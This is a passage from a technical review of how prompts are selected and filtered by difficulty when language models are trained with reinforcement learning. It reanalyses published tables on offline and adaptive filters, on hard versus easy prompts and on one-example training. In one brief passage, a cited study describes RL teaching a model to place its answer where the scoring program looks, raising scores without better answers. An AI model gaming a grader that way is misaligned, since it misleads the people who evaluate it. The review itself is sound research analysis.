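| Offline, without never-solved prompts | 32.7 | 34.1 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| Offline, without always-solved prompts | 30.5 | 34.9 | 45.8 | 47.1 |
| Offline, without either | 30.3 | 35.3 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| Random 40% at each step | 27.3 | 31.5 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 23.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
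| Learning-Zone Energy | 31.0 | 37.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |

With the smaller model, the three offline filters beat the baseline by 1.5 to 2.7 points. With the larger model, all three fell below the baseline and did about as well as selecting a random 40 percent of prompts. Cui and colleagues nevertheless write that all the offline filters improve slightly on the baseline. They also print an average of 46.5 for the filter that removed never-solved prompts, but its three scores average 45.5.

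Learning-Zone Energy, the adaptive method, had the highest average for both models, but much of its lead comes from a few contest problems. AMC23 has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points. The AIME25 scores are consistent with three answers to each of 30 problems. For the smaller model, the method's lead over the best offline filter came from two more AMC23 problems, two more AIME25 answers and 0.7 points on DAPO-MATH. The largest gain highlighted in the paper, 45.9 percent on AIME25, is a rise from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 90.

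The DAPO-MATH scores are less coarse, and the adaptive method has almost no advantage on them. With the smaller model, it scored 1.7 points lower than the offline filter that removed never-solved prompts. With the larger model, it scored 0.4 points higher than the best offline filter.

Cui and colleagues also report each run's highest score rather than its final score. This favors runs with large random fluctuations. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured average has an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. Reporting the highest score can also hide harm from stale labels, which should grow during training, because that score may come from a checkpoint before the harm appeared. The table therefore can't confirm the paper's explanation that the offline filters' gains level off because their labels go out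 of date.

Before ranking the prompts, the method adds random numbers to their scores. The paper calls these "small Gumbel perturbations", but their standard deviation is about 1.28, while the scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. If half the prompts scored 0 and half scored 0.5, a prompt with a score of 0 would still have about a 32 percent chance of selection, compared with 48 percent for a prompt with a score of 0.5. If the code follows the paper's formula, the method differs only moderately from random selection, and its lead of 3 to 6 points over random selection is surprisingly large.

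One adaptive method, Reinforce-Rej, performed worse than the baseline and every offline filter. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the method permanently removes a prompt the first time all its rollouts get the same reward. This can happen by chance even to prompts that often produce mixed rewards, so the pool quickly loses useful prompts. Wei Xiong and colleagues found that a version that ignored groups with identical rewards matched GRPO. Adaptive selection thus seems to need a way to bring back discarded prompts.

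### Filtering by range, by correctness and by signal

S²R, which trains models to check and correct their own answers, filters the questions again in every iteration and trains on the same answers that supplied the labels, so the labels have little time to become outdated. The experiment used offline reinforcement learning rather than GRPO and started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 59.3 percent on seven benchmarks after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

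| Pass rates kept | Questions kept | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 1,805 | 61.6 | 69.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2,516 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 4,448 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| All | All | 60.9 | 66.4 |

Training on any of the three bands beat training on the full set. The averages over all benchmarks differed by at most 1 point and showed no clear trend, but they include AIME and AMC, which together contain only 70 problems. Without those two, the filtered runs led by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and the bands with harder questions did better. The policy reached these scores with far fewer questions, so a small set can be enough when its labels are fresh.

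An offline filter can also help by removing faulty tasks. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that some programming problems had tests that rejected correct code. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 16 solutions to each problem and kept only the problems it solved at least half the time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 100 steps, with and without the filter. The filtered run improved more steadily and ended with a higher score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems.

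This filter keeps problems that are easy for a strong model, while most difficulty bands in use favor problems that are hard for the policy. It probably removes some sound but difficult problems along with the broken ones. Su and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer correct solutions being marked wrong. If they are right, the gain should last as the policy improves, because faulty tests stay faulty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking a dataset once is enough, but only weak evidence that its difficulty can also be chosen once.

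In another experiment, Su and colleagues dropped unanimous groups during math training without replacing them, so the runs with and without this filter generated the same number of rollouts per step. The model's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the filter and fluctuated without it, although training reward grew steadily in both runs. Su and colleagues suggest that unanimous groups dilute the signal from the others. The loss is averaged over the batch, so if unanimous groups make up 60 percent of the batch, dropping them makes the average gradient 2.5 times as large. The filter may therefore have acted partly as a higher learning rate, although common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and would cancel much of a constant difference.

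Su and colleagues also tested the kind of filter that self-training uses, which keeps only correct answers. They fine-tuned models on another model's solutions to math problems, with or without the incorrect ones, and then scored the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

| Problems in the fine-tuning set | Answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct only | 45.00 | 31.25 | 20.79 |
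| Easy | Correct and incorrect | 40.22 | 30.63 | 20.07 |
| Hard | Correct only | 45.63 | 33.13 | 25.81 |
| Hard | Correct and incorrect | 47.29 | 33.54 | 26.88 |

Removing incorrect answers helped on easy problems and slightly hurt on hard ones. Su and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts at hard problems help a model explore and tell good reasoning from bad. They left their own fine-tuning data unfiltered because 88 percent of it was hard. The losses were at most 1.7 points, and each AIME test has only 30 problems, so it is safer to conclude that filtering answers mattered less on hard problems than on easy ones. The answers also came from another model, and a policy's own mistakes may have a different effect.

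### A fixed schedule that beat adaptive selection

*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, Li's student project for a Stanford course, compared a fixed schedule with adaptive selection. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The training method subtracts the average reward of a prompt's other rollouts from each rollout's reward, so a prompt has no effect when all its rollouts receive the same reward, as in GRPO.

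The fixed schedule used only three-number problems for the first half of training and both kinds for the second. It ordered the prompts but discarded none, so it isn't an offline filter. The adaptive method sampled each prompt in proportion to 0.05 + p(1 − p), where p is a running estimate of the prompt's pass rate, and gave untried prompts a weight of 4.

| Selection | All test problems | Three numbers | Four numbers |
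|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 74.2% | 33.4% |
| Fixed schedule | 56.2% | 76.8% | 37.3% |
| Adaptive | 39.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% |

Li concludes that the model forgot easy problems because the adaptive method stopped training on them, while the fixed schedule kept including them. Forgetting is a real risk of this kind of selection, but it doesn't explain the results well. Accuracy fell by about 26 percent of its baseline value on both kinds of problem, including the four-number ones, which the method should have favored as the model learned to solve the easier ones.

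Another reason for doubt is that the weight for a new prompt is at least 13 times the largest weight a prompt already tried can have. The whole run drew only 12,800 prompts. With a pool of 25,000, more than nine in ten draws would still be new prompts at the end of training, so the method would behave much like uniform sampling. Li acknowledges that the method takes full effect only once it has tried most of the pool. Something other than the choice of prompts may therefore have caused much of the fall.

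Li ran each method once and tested it on 50 problems. The fixed schedule's gain of 3.2 points (reported as 9 in the paper's conclusion) could easily be noise, though the adaptive method's loss of almost 14 is harder to dismiss. At the step 69 checkpoint of the fixed-schedule run, the model gave no answer in 22 percent of its attempts. By step 100, this had fallen to 2.9 percent, so the results can depend considerably on which checkpoint is tested.

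### When one filter may be enough

Filtering a pool once, before training, seems most useful when many of its prompts will stay useless throughout training. These include broken tasks, as in the programming data that Su and colleagues cleaned, and problems the policy won't be able to solve even after training. The stalled *INTELLECT-2* run suggests that having many such prompts can slow training severely.

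The choice of labeling model may also matter. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, difficulty labels from a somewhat stronger model gave better results than labels from the starting policy, with or without ordering. A developer who can filter only once might therefore choose examples whose difficulty suits the policy halfway through training. Filtering helped the smaller of the two Qwen2.5-Math models but not the larger one, though two models are too few to show that size was the reason.

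Refreshing the labels from time to time, as S²R does, can be a compromise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with influence scores, selecting prompts once did slightly worse on the target benchmarks than using the full dataset, while selecting them again in every phase did slightly better. Pass-rate labels may not become outdated in the same way, but this is one of the few comparisons between using the same score once and using it repeatedly.

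### Unequal budgets and other confounds

Runs with the same number of training steps can use different amounts of compute. All the 3-billion-parameter runs trained on 256 rollouts per step, but the adaptive runs also generated rollouts that they discarded. If 40 percent of prompts fell in the band, filling a batch would take 640 rollouts. A narrow band is especially wasteful. With 16 rollouts per prompt and a band of 0.4 to 0.6, even a prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 has a 45 percent chance of rejection.

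Bae and colleagues measured training time and found that adaptive selection passed unfiltered GRPO's best validation reward sooner than GRPO reached it, although the full run took longer with the narrowest band. They didn't compare training time for the offline filters, which avoid most of the rollouts that adaptive selection discards during training but need rollouts to label the examples. Adaptive selection's lead over offline filtering could therefore shrink if both had the same total budget.

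The methods also differ in how many useful groups each batch contains. If half the groups in an unfiltered batch of 16 are unanimous, only eight are useful, while adaptive selection always supplies 16. Adaptive selection's advantage may come from the extra useful groups as much as from the choice of prompts. Chakma and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on removing hard prompts by filling every batch with mixed groups, and the difference they found between a narrow and a broad filter was too small to detect.

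Selecting a similar number of prompts at random can show whether a filter's effect comes from which prompts it keeps or from how many. *Buffer Matters* (2026) compared three ways of selecting newly sampled groups for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each keeping roughly 40 to 60 percent of the groups. One removed only unanimous groups, another favored pass rates near 0.5, and the third chose at random. Favoring pass rates near 0.5 gave the strongest signal early in training, but the paper suggests that it reduced diversity by removing useful groups that were slightly easier or harder. Cui and colleagues also tested random selection, but it serves as this kind of control only for their own method, because the offline filters kept different numbers of prompts.

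Most of these comparisons also give a single score per method, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. Given the variation Chakma and colleagues found between their runs, comparing one run per method would not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.3 points on 500 problems. The gap between adaptive selection and the better offline filter in the 3-billion-parameter experiment was close to this, at 1.4 points, and part of that experiment's average came from smaller tests.

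Researchers who propose an adaptive method also tend to tune it more carefully than its competitors. Bae and colleagues tried 11 adaptive settings but only one offline band. Cui and colleagues tested different weights for m in their formula on AMC23 and AIME25, two of the three benchmarks in their main comparison. On those two, the smaller model averaged 41.4 percent with the weight they chose, 39.1 without m, and 37.8 with the offline filter that removed both kinds of unanimous prompt. Almost two-thirds of the adaptive method's lead on these benchmarks therefore came from including m at the weight that scored best on the same problems.

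## Which difficulties to keep, and what removal loses

Most published filters favor hard prompts. But three experiments that trained only on hard prompts got very different results, from the largest gains of any selection to a slight loss. Much of the disagreement arises because each experiment defined "hard" differently.

### Three experiments on hard prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset a developer on a small budget should choose. They tested grade-school math problems from GSM8K and puzzles about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The starting model attempted each math problem 5 times and each puzzle 10 times. They then ran GRPO on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth near the median or a random tenth. Each run had 1,000 steps, with one prompt and eight rollouts per step. The table shows the gain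 in GSM8K accuracy in points, with the share of steps that had a mixed group in parentheses.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Median tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (4%) | 26.7 (25%) | 34.2 (34%) | 29.5 (19%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (8%) | 24.3 (19%) | 39.4 (30%) | 34.9 (18%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (7%) | 28.5 (23%) | 37.3 (40%) | 36.2 (22%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (21%) | 39.4 (42%) | 40.3 (55%) | 39.4 (39%) |

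The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 47 percent, but the largest gain in its tables is 40.3 points. For three of the four models, training on the hardest tenth of the examples worked far better than training on the easiest tenth. It beat training on a random tenth, which is closer to what a developer would get without a filter, by only 1.0 to 4.7 points. On the puzzles, it beat random selection by 4 to 15 points, but the test had only 125 puzzles and the hardest tenth of the training set had 12.

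Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to the number of mixed groups. With Qwen3-4B, the easiest tenth produced 37 useful updates in 1,000 steps and the hardest tenth produced 341. The number of mixed groups can't be the whole explanation, because the median tenth gave more of them than the random tenth for all four models but a smaller gain for three. The random tenth covers a wider range of difficulty, which may also help. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) suggests that a broad, smooth range of difficulty can be better than only easy or only hard prompts, because learning transfers poorly between difficulty levels.

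Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, got a less favorable result. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, then measured its pass rate on each one with 64 rollouts. They discarded the problems it never solved, grouped the rest by pass rate and trained a separate policy on each group. The reward barely rose on the hard groups, even in longer runs.

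They also measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The next table shows pass@128 in percent after training on different parts of the data.

| Training set | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Qwen, Minerva | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, OlympiadBench | Llama, Minerva | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
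| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 | — | — | — |

In all six comparisons, training on hard problems gave a higher pass@128 than training on all problems. It beat the starting model in only three, by at most 1.1 points, so much of its advantage came from preserving what the model could already do. The hard problems also produced smaller gradients, so the model may have kept those abilities because training changed it less.

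Results on problems that the starting model had never solved are better evidence of new ability. Hard-only training steadily raised pass@128 on these problems and did much better on them than training on everything. But when Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 over all problems and average accuracy on MATH-500 both fell. They ran each configuration once.

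In the third experiment, *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to find objects in images. For example, a user might say they need something to hold soapy water, and the model has to draw a box around a bucket. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. After 500 steps of training on prompts that the fine-tuned starting model failed, the share of correct boxes fell from 61.7 to 60.8 percent. With randomly chosen prompts, it rose to 64.5 percent.

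The test set has 10,000 examples, so the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.9-point drop could be noise, but the 3.7-point gap to random selection is too large to be noise.

### Why the results differ

The definition of "hard" probably matters most. Suppose two problems start with a pass rate of 0.05, and training raises the first to 0.8 but leaves the second unchanged. Pikus and colleagues would count both as hard, because they use the starting model's pass rates. Nguyen and colleagues would count only the second, because they use the pass rates after training. Their hard set therefore consists of problems the model failed to learn in an earlier run, so slow learning is partly built into the selection.

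The hardest tenth in the GSM8K experiment was probably much easier to learn. Qwen3-4B had a pass rate below 25 percent on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, so it may have failed all five labeling attempts on most of the hardest tenth. But during training, about a third of the groups for these problems contained both correct and incorrect answers, so the model could sometimes solve many of them.

In the vision experiment, prompts that always failed could do harm because the reward included the amount of overlap, which varies even among wrong boxes. On prompts with no correct box in eight rollouts, the overlap averaged 0.054, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If only the overlap varied, a box with an overlap of 0.12 would have an advantage of about +1, although it missed the object almost entirely. GRPO would then reinforce that rollout about as strongly as a correct answer in a group where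 half the answers were correct.

Easy prompts are a poor choice mainly when the starting model has already mastered them. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker on GSM8K than the other models, so even the easiest tenth of prompts produced mixed groups in a fifth of the steps. Training on that tenth improved the model by 36.5 points, only 3.8 fewer than training on the hardest tenth.

Qwen3-4B failed so many of GSM8K's grade-school math problems that some of the failures may also have been failures of format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can teach a model to write its answer where the scoring program looks for it, which raises the score without improving the answers. A prompt that the model fails for this reason looks hard, but passing it takes only a small change in the policy.

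The runs also differed in length. Pikus and colleagues used 8,000 rollouts per run on GSM8K. The shorter run by Nguyen and colleagues used at least 131,000, assuming that its batch size of 256 counts rollouts rather than prompts, and forgetting became clear only in a run four times as long. The GSM8K runs may therefore have ended before forgetting became a problem. However, they used a learning rate 30 times as high, so rollout counts alone don't show which policy changed more.

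Finally, the experiments used different measures, and a hard-only run can improve on one while getting worse on another. If one problem's pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.03 while another's falls from 0.9 to 0.6, average accuracy across the two drops by 14 points. Yet pass@128 rises from 0.72 to 0.98 on the first problem and stays at nearly 1 on the second.

*CircuitLens* (2026), which selects prompts using a score based on the model's internal circuits, found almost no relation between training reward and accuracy on new problems. The selection with the lowest final reward (0.265) had the highest GSM8K accuracy (85.8 percent). So the small reward gains on hard problems are compatible with the larger test gains on GSM8K.

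### What removing easy prompts loses

A prompt that the policy always solves gives GRPO no reward signal, but removing it is harmless only while the policy keeps solving it. If training on other prompts lowers its pass rate, some of its groups will again contain both successes and failures. When one of eight rollouts fails, that rollout has an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the policy strongly away from the mistake. Easy prompts can therefore correct forgetting when it begins, and filtering them out loses this correction.

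Nguyen and colleagues show the danger most clearly with a small image classifier. They trained it mostly on a few common classes of handwritten digits, then used GRPO on a set dominated by rare digits. Pass@k rose at first, then fell as the classifier got steadily worse at the common digits. Their language model's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell, which suggests the same process.

Training on easy prompts can preserve skills that are already reliable, but the model can still lose unusual solutions that are occasionally needed. Training on all the MATH problems, including the easy ones, lowered pass@128 in all six comparisons with the starting model. A problem's pass@128 stays above one half until its pass rate falls to about 0.5 percent, so the losses probably came mainly from problems that the model had rarely solved.

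A small share of easy prompts may be enough, but the evidence is indirect. Sun and colleagues got their best reported results with one hard prompt for every six medium and three easy ones, after removing prompts with no correct rollouts. They included the easy prompts for stability but didn't test the same mixture without them. In their main results, the complete method scored 65.2 percent, only 0.7 points above random selection. Sampling around a middle difficulty also beat random selection, by 0.9 points, so the exact proportions probably matter little.

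If easy prompts make up a tenth of each batch, they use about a tenth of the rollouts. That is a reasonable use of rollouts in a long run on hard problems, where forgetting has time to develop. In a short run, those rollouts may be more useful on other prompts.

### What removing never-solved prompts loses

Training only on prompts that the policy never solves can fail completely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every rollout failed. The remedy was to start with an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that some groups contained both successful and failed rollouts.

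A model can learn to solve the same kind of task if training also includes easier versions. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the center to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found the path, and training with a version of GRPO did not improve it.

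Three methods designed for rare rewards failed as well. Two score individual steps by how much they improve the chance of success, but the scores are all zero if no continuation succeeds. When one of these two used a stronger model to judge the steps, the scores were no longer all zero, but the answers did not improve. The third method encourages varied attempts so that one might succeed, but it made training unstable.

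Prakash and Buvanesh then filled half the training set with smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which the starting model could sometimes solve. Without any change to the training algorithm, a model trained on this mixture learned to solve about 85 percent of the large graphs too. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65 percent of the large ones.

The second figure is especially relevant to offline filtering. A filter would have removed the large graphs because their pass rate was zero, and training on the rest would still have made most of the large graphs solvable. Keeping them added about 20 points. Such a filter therefore loses later practice on tasks that transfer has made solvable, and a developer could recover some of that practice by measuring the discarded prompts' pass rates again.

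Not every easy task helped. When the other half of the training set had graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. When the paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases, it solved the easy half and made no progress on the large graphs. Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts worked, so the developer didn't need to know in advance which ones would help. The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and math problems aren't arranged in such an orderly series.

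Partial credit can also help with tasks that have a pass rate of zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks for which no sampled program passed every test. GRPO failed when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. The model began to learn when it was rewarded for the share of tests passed, but progress soon leveled off with fewer than 1 percent of programs passing every test. When training then switched back to the strict reward, the model eventually found complete solutions and learned to produce them consistently. A filter based on the strict reward would have discarded all these tasks.

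These results don't justify keeping every prompt with no successes. Some are broken, and Chen and colleagues found that models improve little on others even after correct rollouts appear. Keeping such prompts makes the most sense when the training set also contains easier tasks that require the same skills.

### Training on one or two prompts

A model can improve greatly from training on a single prompt, which is surprising if hard and easy prompts are both worth keeping. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 copies of one geometry problem, with eight rollouts per copy at every step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. The average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent,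 compared with 35.9 percent for the larger set.

Training on a second problem, which asks for a wind speed, raised the MATH500 score almost as much, and the model could already do most of the problem before training. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, about 58 percent of the time. It gave the answer key's value, 12.8, only 6 percent of the time. If the verifier accepted only 12.8, a filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would have discarded this one, despite the large gain from training on it.

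Accuracy on each of the two problems approached 100 percent within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. With 128 groups per step, even a pass rate of 0.99 gives about ten groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so there was still some reward signal. Training also included a bonus for higher entropy, and without it there was little improvement after step 150.

Much of the gain on MATH500 didn't require any information about correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps with only the entropy bonus and no reward, and its accuracy reached 63.4 percent. This produced nearly three quarters of the MATH500 gain from training on the geometry problem, though only about 40 percent of the gain on the six-benchmark average. Training on a problem with a wrong answer key still raised MATH500 accuracy by 18 points, and training on one that was too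 hard raised it by 9. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether from one example or many, to the model learning the expected answer format.

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen some of the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the model family's gains from random or incorrect rewards to memorized benchmark data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting evidence, including experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help. Either way, a large gain on MATH500 is weak evidence that these models learned new mathematics from the training prompts.

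In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two prompts, one hard and one easy. The policy solves the hard one about one time in eight, so GRPO strongly reinforces each rare success. It solves the easy one about seven times in eight, so GRPO strongly penalizes each rare failure. The table shows accuracy in percent, with one attempt per problem except in the last column.

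| Training prompts | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 | MATH500, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 94.3 |
| 1,209 prompts | 10.4 | 61.5 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Two with the most variable training accuracy | 3.6 | 46.7 | 67.5 | 95.4 |
| One hard and one easy (main pair) | 5.1 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 95.5 |
| One hard and one easy (another pair) | 10.7 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 95.7 |

The main pair scored far below the full set with one attempt per problem, but above it on MATH500 with 64 attempts. This resembles the hard-only results of Nguyen and colleagues, where limited training also preserved more of the model's rare solutions. The other pair nearly matched the full set with one attempt and still had a higher pass@64 than the full set.

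It's hard to tell how much of this came from the choice of prompts. Pang and colleagues also changed the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −100, and they credit this change with raising pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 16.3 to 22.2 percent for the main pair. But when every answer is either right or wrong, GRPO's advantage calculation cancels the change almost exactly. They tried five penalties that should have been equivalent, and AMC23 accuracy ranged from 41.0 to 48.0 percent. Ordinary variation between runs may therefore explain the main pair's advantage over the variable prompts. Three other pairs scored 57.4 to 61.2 percent on AMC23, a lead too large for such variation alone to explain.

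Successful training on one or two prompts doesn't show that a developer can safely discard the rest. Wang and colleagues found their examples after training on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already writes long solutions and so probably has less to gain from learning a format. It scored 80.6 percent on AMC23 after training on the larger set and 71.6 percent after training on a single example.

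When a filtered set matches the full set's score, that is weak evidence that the filter chose well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.8 percent on six benchmarks after training on all 1,209 problems, 42.5 percent with 16 selected problems, and 40.2 percent with 16 random ones. Randomly removing almost 99 percent of the data lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so a filter that removes half the prompts without lowering the score may have chosen no better than chance.

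## Updating the selection during training

The fourth premise of the argument against filtering only once is that the benefit of updating the selection justifies the compute. Most of that compute goes to rollouts. Suppose a developer labels each of 10,000 prompts with 16 rollouts, or 160,000 in total. A 500-step training run with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt uses about 2.05 million rollouts, or 4,096 per step. Labeling the pool therefore takes as many rollouts as about 39 training steps, so relabeling is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than 39 extra steps would.

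Replacing unanimous groups during training takes far more rollouts than labeling the pool once. If half of all groups are unanimous and the training program replaces every one, the run generates 4.1 million rollouts. The extra 2.05 million would be enough to label the pool almost 13 times.

### Filtering again between stages

The least frequent updates happen between training stages. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on math and programming problems in two stages, allowing longer answers in the second. When a new stage began, they dropped every prompt the policy had fully solved in the previous one. The training rollouts already show which prompts these are, so this update needs no extra rollouts.

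The filter before training took much more compute. He et al. sampled about 1.8 million rollouts, 16 for each of 105,000 math problems and 8 for each of 13,700 programming problems. The released model trained for 1,000 steps on about 4.3 million rollouts. The filter removed 63 percent of the problems because the starting model always or never solved them. If the run had included these problems and the share that were always or never solved had stayed at 63 percent, about 2.7 million of its rollouts would have gone to unanimous groups. Filtering therefore probably saved more rollouts than it used, although the rollouts used for labeling could be twice as long as those in the first stage of training.

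The update between stages only removes prompts. The starting model never solved 21 percent of the math problems, and these stay out even if the policy could now solve some of them. Retrying these roughly 22,000 problems with 16 rollouts each would take about 350,000 rollouts, 8 percent of the number used in the run. The report includes separate tests of the data mixture, the sampling temperature and several other parts of the recipe, but not of this filter.

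Washbourne and colleagues measure prompt difficulty again between the major stages of reinforcement learning, using the current policy. Their model's answers had a median length of about 17,600 tokens in the first stage, so full rollouts would take a lot of compute. They therefore filter in two passes. The model first answers without extended reasoning, then reasons at length but under a lower token limit than in training. These shortcuts are fairly safe because the filter removes only easy prompts. A low limit can make an easy prompt look hard, so the filter keeps a prompt it should have dropped, but it is unlikely to make a hard prompt look easy.

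A developer can also wait to label some of the data until it is needed for training. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, did this with a 30-billion-parameter agent that searches the web, runs code and plans by predicting the results of its actions. They filtered part of their data before reinforcement learning and trained for 160 steps, about one pass over the 20,700 prompts they had selected. They then used the current checkpoint to filter more data for the last 40 steps. Labeling in installments takes no more rollouts than labeling everything at the start, and the labels for the later prompts come from a more recent checkpoint.

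Deng and colleagues also stopped sampling a prompt once they knew whether their filter would keep it. The filter kept prompts with one to six successes in eight attempts, so one success and two failures are enough to keep a prompt. At a pass rate of 0.5, reaching that point takes an average of 4.4 attempts, sampled one at a time. A prompt that the policy never solves still takes all eight. For web questions, where each attempt is expensive, they used another model's answers instead of the policy's.

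In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested updating the selection between stages. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Polaris, a recipe in which the current policy relabels the whole training set at each stage. The model averaged 38.7 percent on five math benchmarks, compared with 37.9 percent for GRPO without a filter, and training took 11 percent more GPU hours.

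### Filtering before training and in every batch

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a Korean and English reasoning model whose developers used both kinds of filter. Before training, they removed prompts that the starting model always or never solved. During training, they also dropped groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. NAVER Cloud reports that the second filter still brought substantial benefits after the first, but gives no figures.

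Drift is one likely reason for the benefit, since a prompt that passed the first filter can become too easy. Another could be the reward, which includes format and language scores, as Bae and colleagues' reward did. GRPO could therefore train on trivial differences within a group of correct answers. The second filter depends only on correctness, so it also removes these groups.

Discarded groups don't have to delay training, though every discarded rollout still uses compute. NAVER's inference machines work on several prompts at once and keep generating until they have enough usable rollouts for a batch, so replacements are often ready in time.

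### Predicting which prompts to skip

A program can save those rollouts if it can predict which groups will be unanimous. The simplest prediction uses the last result. Washbourne and colleagues use it to adjust their 400 puzzle generators during training. They raise the difficulty by one level when the policy solves more than 70 percent of a group at the current level, and lower it by one when the policy solves none. With 16 rollouts per group, each scored right or wrong, the difficulty rises after 80 percent of groups if the pass rate is 0.8, but after only 4 percent if it is 0.5. The level therefore changes quickly when the puzzles are too easy and slowly when they are about right.

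A fixed dataset can't supply a new puzzle at every level, so the program has to choose among existing prompts. HIVE, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, combines each prompt's history with a quick check of the current policy. Before generating rollouts, the program goes through these steps:

1. Count z, the number of unanimous groups in a row that the prompt has most recently produced.
2. Compute a history score, a^z, where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and z = 3, the score is 0.125. The minimum is 0.01.
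3. Take a weighted average of this score and one based on the entropy of the policy's last answers to the prompt. The result is the prompt's chance of becoming a candidate.
4. Run the current policy over the text of each candidate and measure the entropy of its predictions for the question's own tokens.
5. Generate rollouts for the half of the candidates with the highest entropy.

The program lowers a when too many groups are unanimous and raises it when few are. It uses separate values of a for prompts that always succeed and prompts that always fail. The fourth step adds 0.82 seconds to each training step, while generating rollouts takes 147 seconds.

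Wu and colleagues compared HIVE with four other methods over 1,000 training steps. GRESO, which Zheng and colleagues propose in *Act Only When It Pays*, uses only the history of rewards. PCL trains a separate model to predict difficulty. Dynamic sampling generates replacements for unanimous groups. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with the number of rollouts, in millions, in parentheses.

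| Model | Fixed filter | PCL | GRESO | HIVE | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.9 (3.3) | 46.2 (3.3) | 48.1 (3.3) | 48.8 (3.1) | 48.4 (7.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 (1.6) | 53.6 (1.6) | 59.4 (1.6) | 60.1 (1.5) | 60.9 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.5 (5.9) | 31.0 (5.9) | 33.9 (5.9) | 34.4 (4.8) | 34.1 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7 (1.6) | 50.7 (1.6) | 54.2 (1.6) | 54.7 (1.5) | 54.1 (3.0) |
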